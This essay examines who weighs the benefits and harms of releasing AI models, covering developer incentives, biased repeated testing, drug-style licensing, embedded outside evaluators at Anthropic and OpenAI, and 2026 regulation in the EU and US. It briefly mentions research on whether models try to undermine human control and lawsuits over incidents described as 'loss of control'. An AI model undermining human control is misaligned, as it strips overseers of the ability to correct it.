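Economists can estimate a product's value to consumers by asking how much money they would want in return for giving it up. In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported that American users wanted an average of $98 to go without generative AI for a month, or roughly $97 billion a year across about 82 million users. This method captures the value of free services, which sales figures miss. But the estimate comes from a survey, and it excludes AI's effects on people who don't use it, including victims of fraud. It also covers all generative AI, whereas withholding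 one new model deprives people only of the improvement over existing models, which may be worth a small fraction of $98 a month.

### When the developer is the judge

The company that will profit from a release usually also decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. It may have the best information, since its staff can study the model during training and correct problems before anyone outside sees it. But its gains and losses differ from everyone else's.

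Let *B* be the total expected benefit of a release and *H* the total expected harm. The developer collects a share *b* of the benefit, mostly as profit, and bears a share *s* of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost reputation. It gains from the release if bB > sH, whereas society as a whole gains only if B > H. The developer therefore profits from a release that does net harm whenever

B < H < (b / s) × B

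In the earlier break-even example, the developer receives a fifth of the benefit and bears a twentieth of the harm, so b / s is 4. Any release whose harm is between one and four times its benefit is then a net gain for the developer but a net loss for society. For example, if a release produces 100 units of benefit and 300 of harm, the developer receives 20 units of benefit and bears 15 of harm. It gains 5 units overall, while society as a whole loses 200.

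Making the developer pay for all the harm would prevent this, but could create the opposite problem. If the developer still collected only a fifth of the benefit, it would withhold any model whose harm was more than a fifth of its benefit, including many that society would want. The developer's interests match society's only when *b* and *s* are equal. A government that makes developers fully liable might therefore also have to pay them for benefits they can't charge for, such as those of a medical model that mainly helps poor patients.

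Profit can also bias the estimates of *B* and *H*. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. If a team reruns the test after each bad result and stops at the first good one, the model has a 27 percent chance of passing within three independent attempts. This can happen without anyone lying, because each repetition may have a plausible excuse, such as a faulty setup. Teams would be much less likely to make this error if they announced in advance how many tests would count and published all of them. For example, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, and the people who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

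### How regulators license drugs

Medicine handles the same conflict of interest differently. A drug company pays for the trials, but it can't sell a new drug until a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examines the results and decides that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. The regulator can also restrict who may prescribe the drug, demand further studies after approval, or withdraw it.

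A regulator can make two mistakes. It can approve a harmful drug, as many countries did with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around 1960. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to clear it in the United States because she found the safety evidence inadequate. A regulator can also refuse or delay a good drug, in which case patients die who could have lived. How much evidence it should demand depends on how costly each mistake would be. If approving a good drug brings a gain of *G*, approving a bad one causes a loss of *L*, and *q* is the chance that the drug is bad, approval makes sense when

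(1 − q) × G > q × L, or q < G / (G + L)

Suppose a cancer drug would bring 80 units of benefit if it works and do 20 units of harm if it doesn't. The regulator should approve it if the chance that it doesn't work is below 80 percent. For a headache pill that would bring 2 units of benefit if it works and do 98 units of harm if it doesn't, the limit is 2 percent. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat did a much more detailed version of this calculation in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), and concluded that the usual standard of evidence was too strict for some of the deadliest diseases.

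A company that bears little of the harm is too eager, but regulators may be too cautious, because the victims of a delay are hard to identify. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure toward caution, which is one reason that people worried about harm from delay distrust licensing.

Licensing would also be harder for AI models than for drugs. A general-purpose model has countless uses, while a drug is approved for only a few. The patient who accepts a drug's risks is usually the one who hopes to benefit, but people harmed by a model may never have agreed to the risk. Drug trials often take years, and an AI model may be out of date within months. Even the laboratory trial, which lasted only eight weeks, did not have its results published until six months after it ended. An AI regulator would have to rely on faster and weaker evidence, or license broad abilities and safeguards that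 several models share.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic's programme began first. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees.

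METR is the only evaluator at this level. Others get less information. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all the evidence because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

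METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate research. It later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the same lines. An outside critic can therefore improve a company's argument without power over its decisions.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ a good deal:

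- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Apollo Research has six people working inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
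- Goodfire is studying the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Several researchers say that this falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

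Publication rules also limit what the public can learn. According to thezvi, Apollo can't publish something it heard from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved such models. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

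Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms that the assessors themselves have published support much of the criticism. The article also reports that three outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

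An evaluator with four months and a right to publish its limitations is still much better than none. It can use its findings to embarrass a company, inform a court or warn customers, all of which make a harmful release more damaging to the company. But no evaluator in either programme has the right to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

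### Laws and the White House accord

Of the main outside checks in place or on the way in early December 2026, the EU's gives officials the clearest power to keep a model off the market:

| Check | Status in early December 2026 | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Working at Anthropic since October; OpenAI's pilots agreed in November | No, they publish findings |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August | Yes, in the EU |
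| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadline on 31 December | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, it mainly requires disclosure and reports |

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict its access to the market, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Unlike the FDA with drugs, the EU doesn't require companies to get approval before releasing a model, so officials have to decide to intervene. The fines alone may not deter a very profitable release, which makes the power to restrict access more important. A company with a turnover of €50 billion, for example, would face a fine of at most €1.5 billion, which it could afford if it expected to earn €5 billion from the model.

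The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance which large-scale risks they will accept, and to send the authorities a report on each model the chapter covers. The companies still write their own criteria, but the EU's AI Office can compare a release with what its developer promised.

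So far, the EU has mostly asked AI providers for information. The AI Office sent them its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents at AI companies as the first real test of the rules. The AI Office may lack the staff to examine many models closely, since the unit that evaluates them had 36 people when the Office's enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Stricter duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, won't apply until December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

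*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the presentation of the White House's accord with six AI companies, said the government has preferred to work with companies instead of regulating them. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes. Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. Each company will decide how to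 respond to any failure its auditor reports.

An executive order from June 2026 provides for a 30-day government review of frontier models before release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the president postponed signing it after the industry objected. PPC Land says the order is meant to let the government see powerful models before the public does. Early access helps the government prepare defences, but does not by itself give it the power to refuse a release. Thirty days would also have been too short for the biology trial, which needed eight weeks for the laboratory work alone.

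State laws concentrate on disclosure. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) confirms that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law will require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. Reporting laws like this one, and audit laws such as the one in Illinois, give officials information they would otherwise have to take on trust. They can also make developers more careful, because a public record of ignored warnings would hurt a developer in court.

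ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the state wins, developers will have to expect to pay for more of the harm their systems cause, which would make some socially harmful releases unprofitable. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage, so it offers little protection against a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it.
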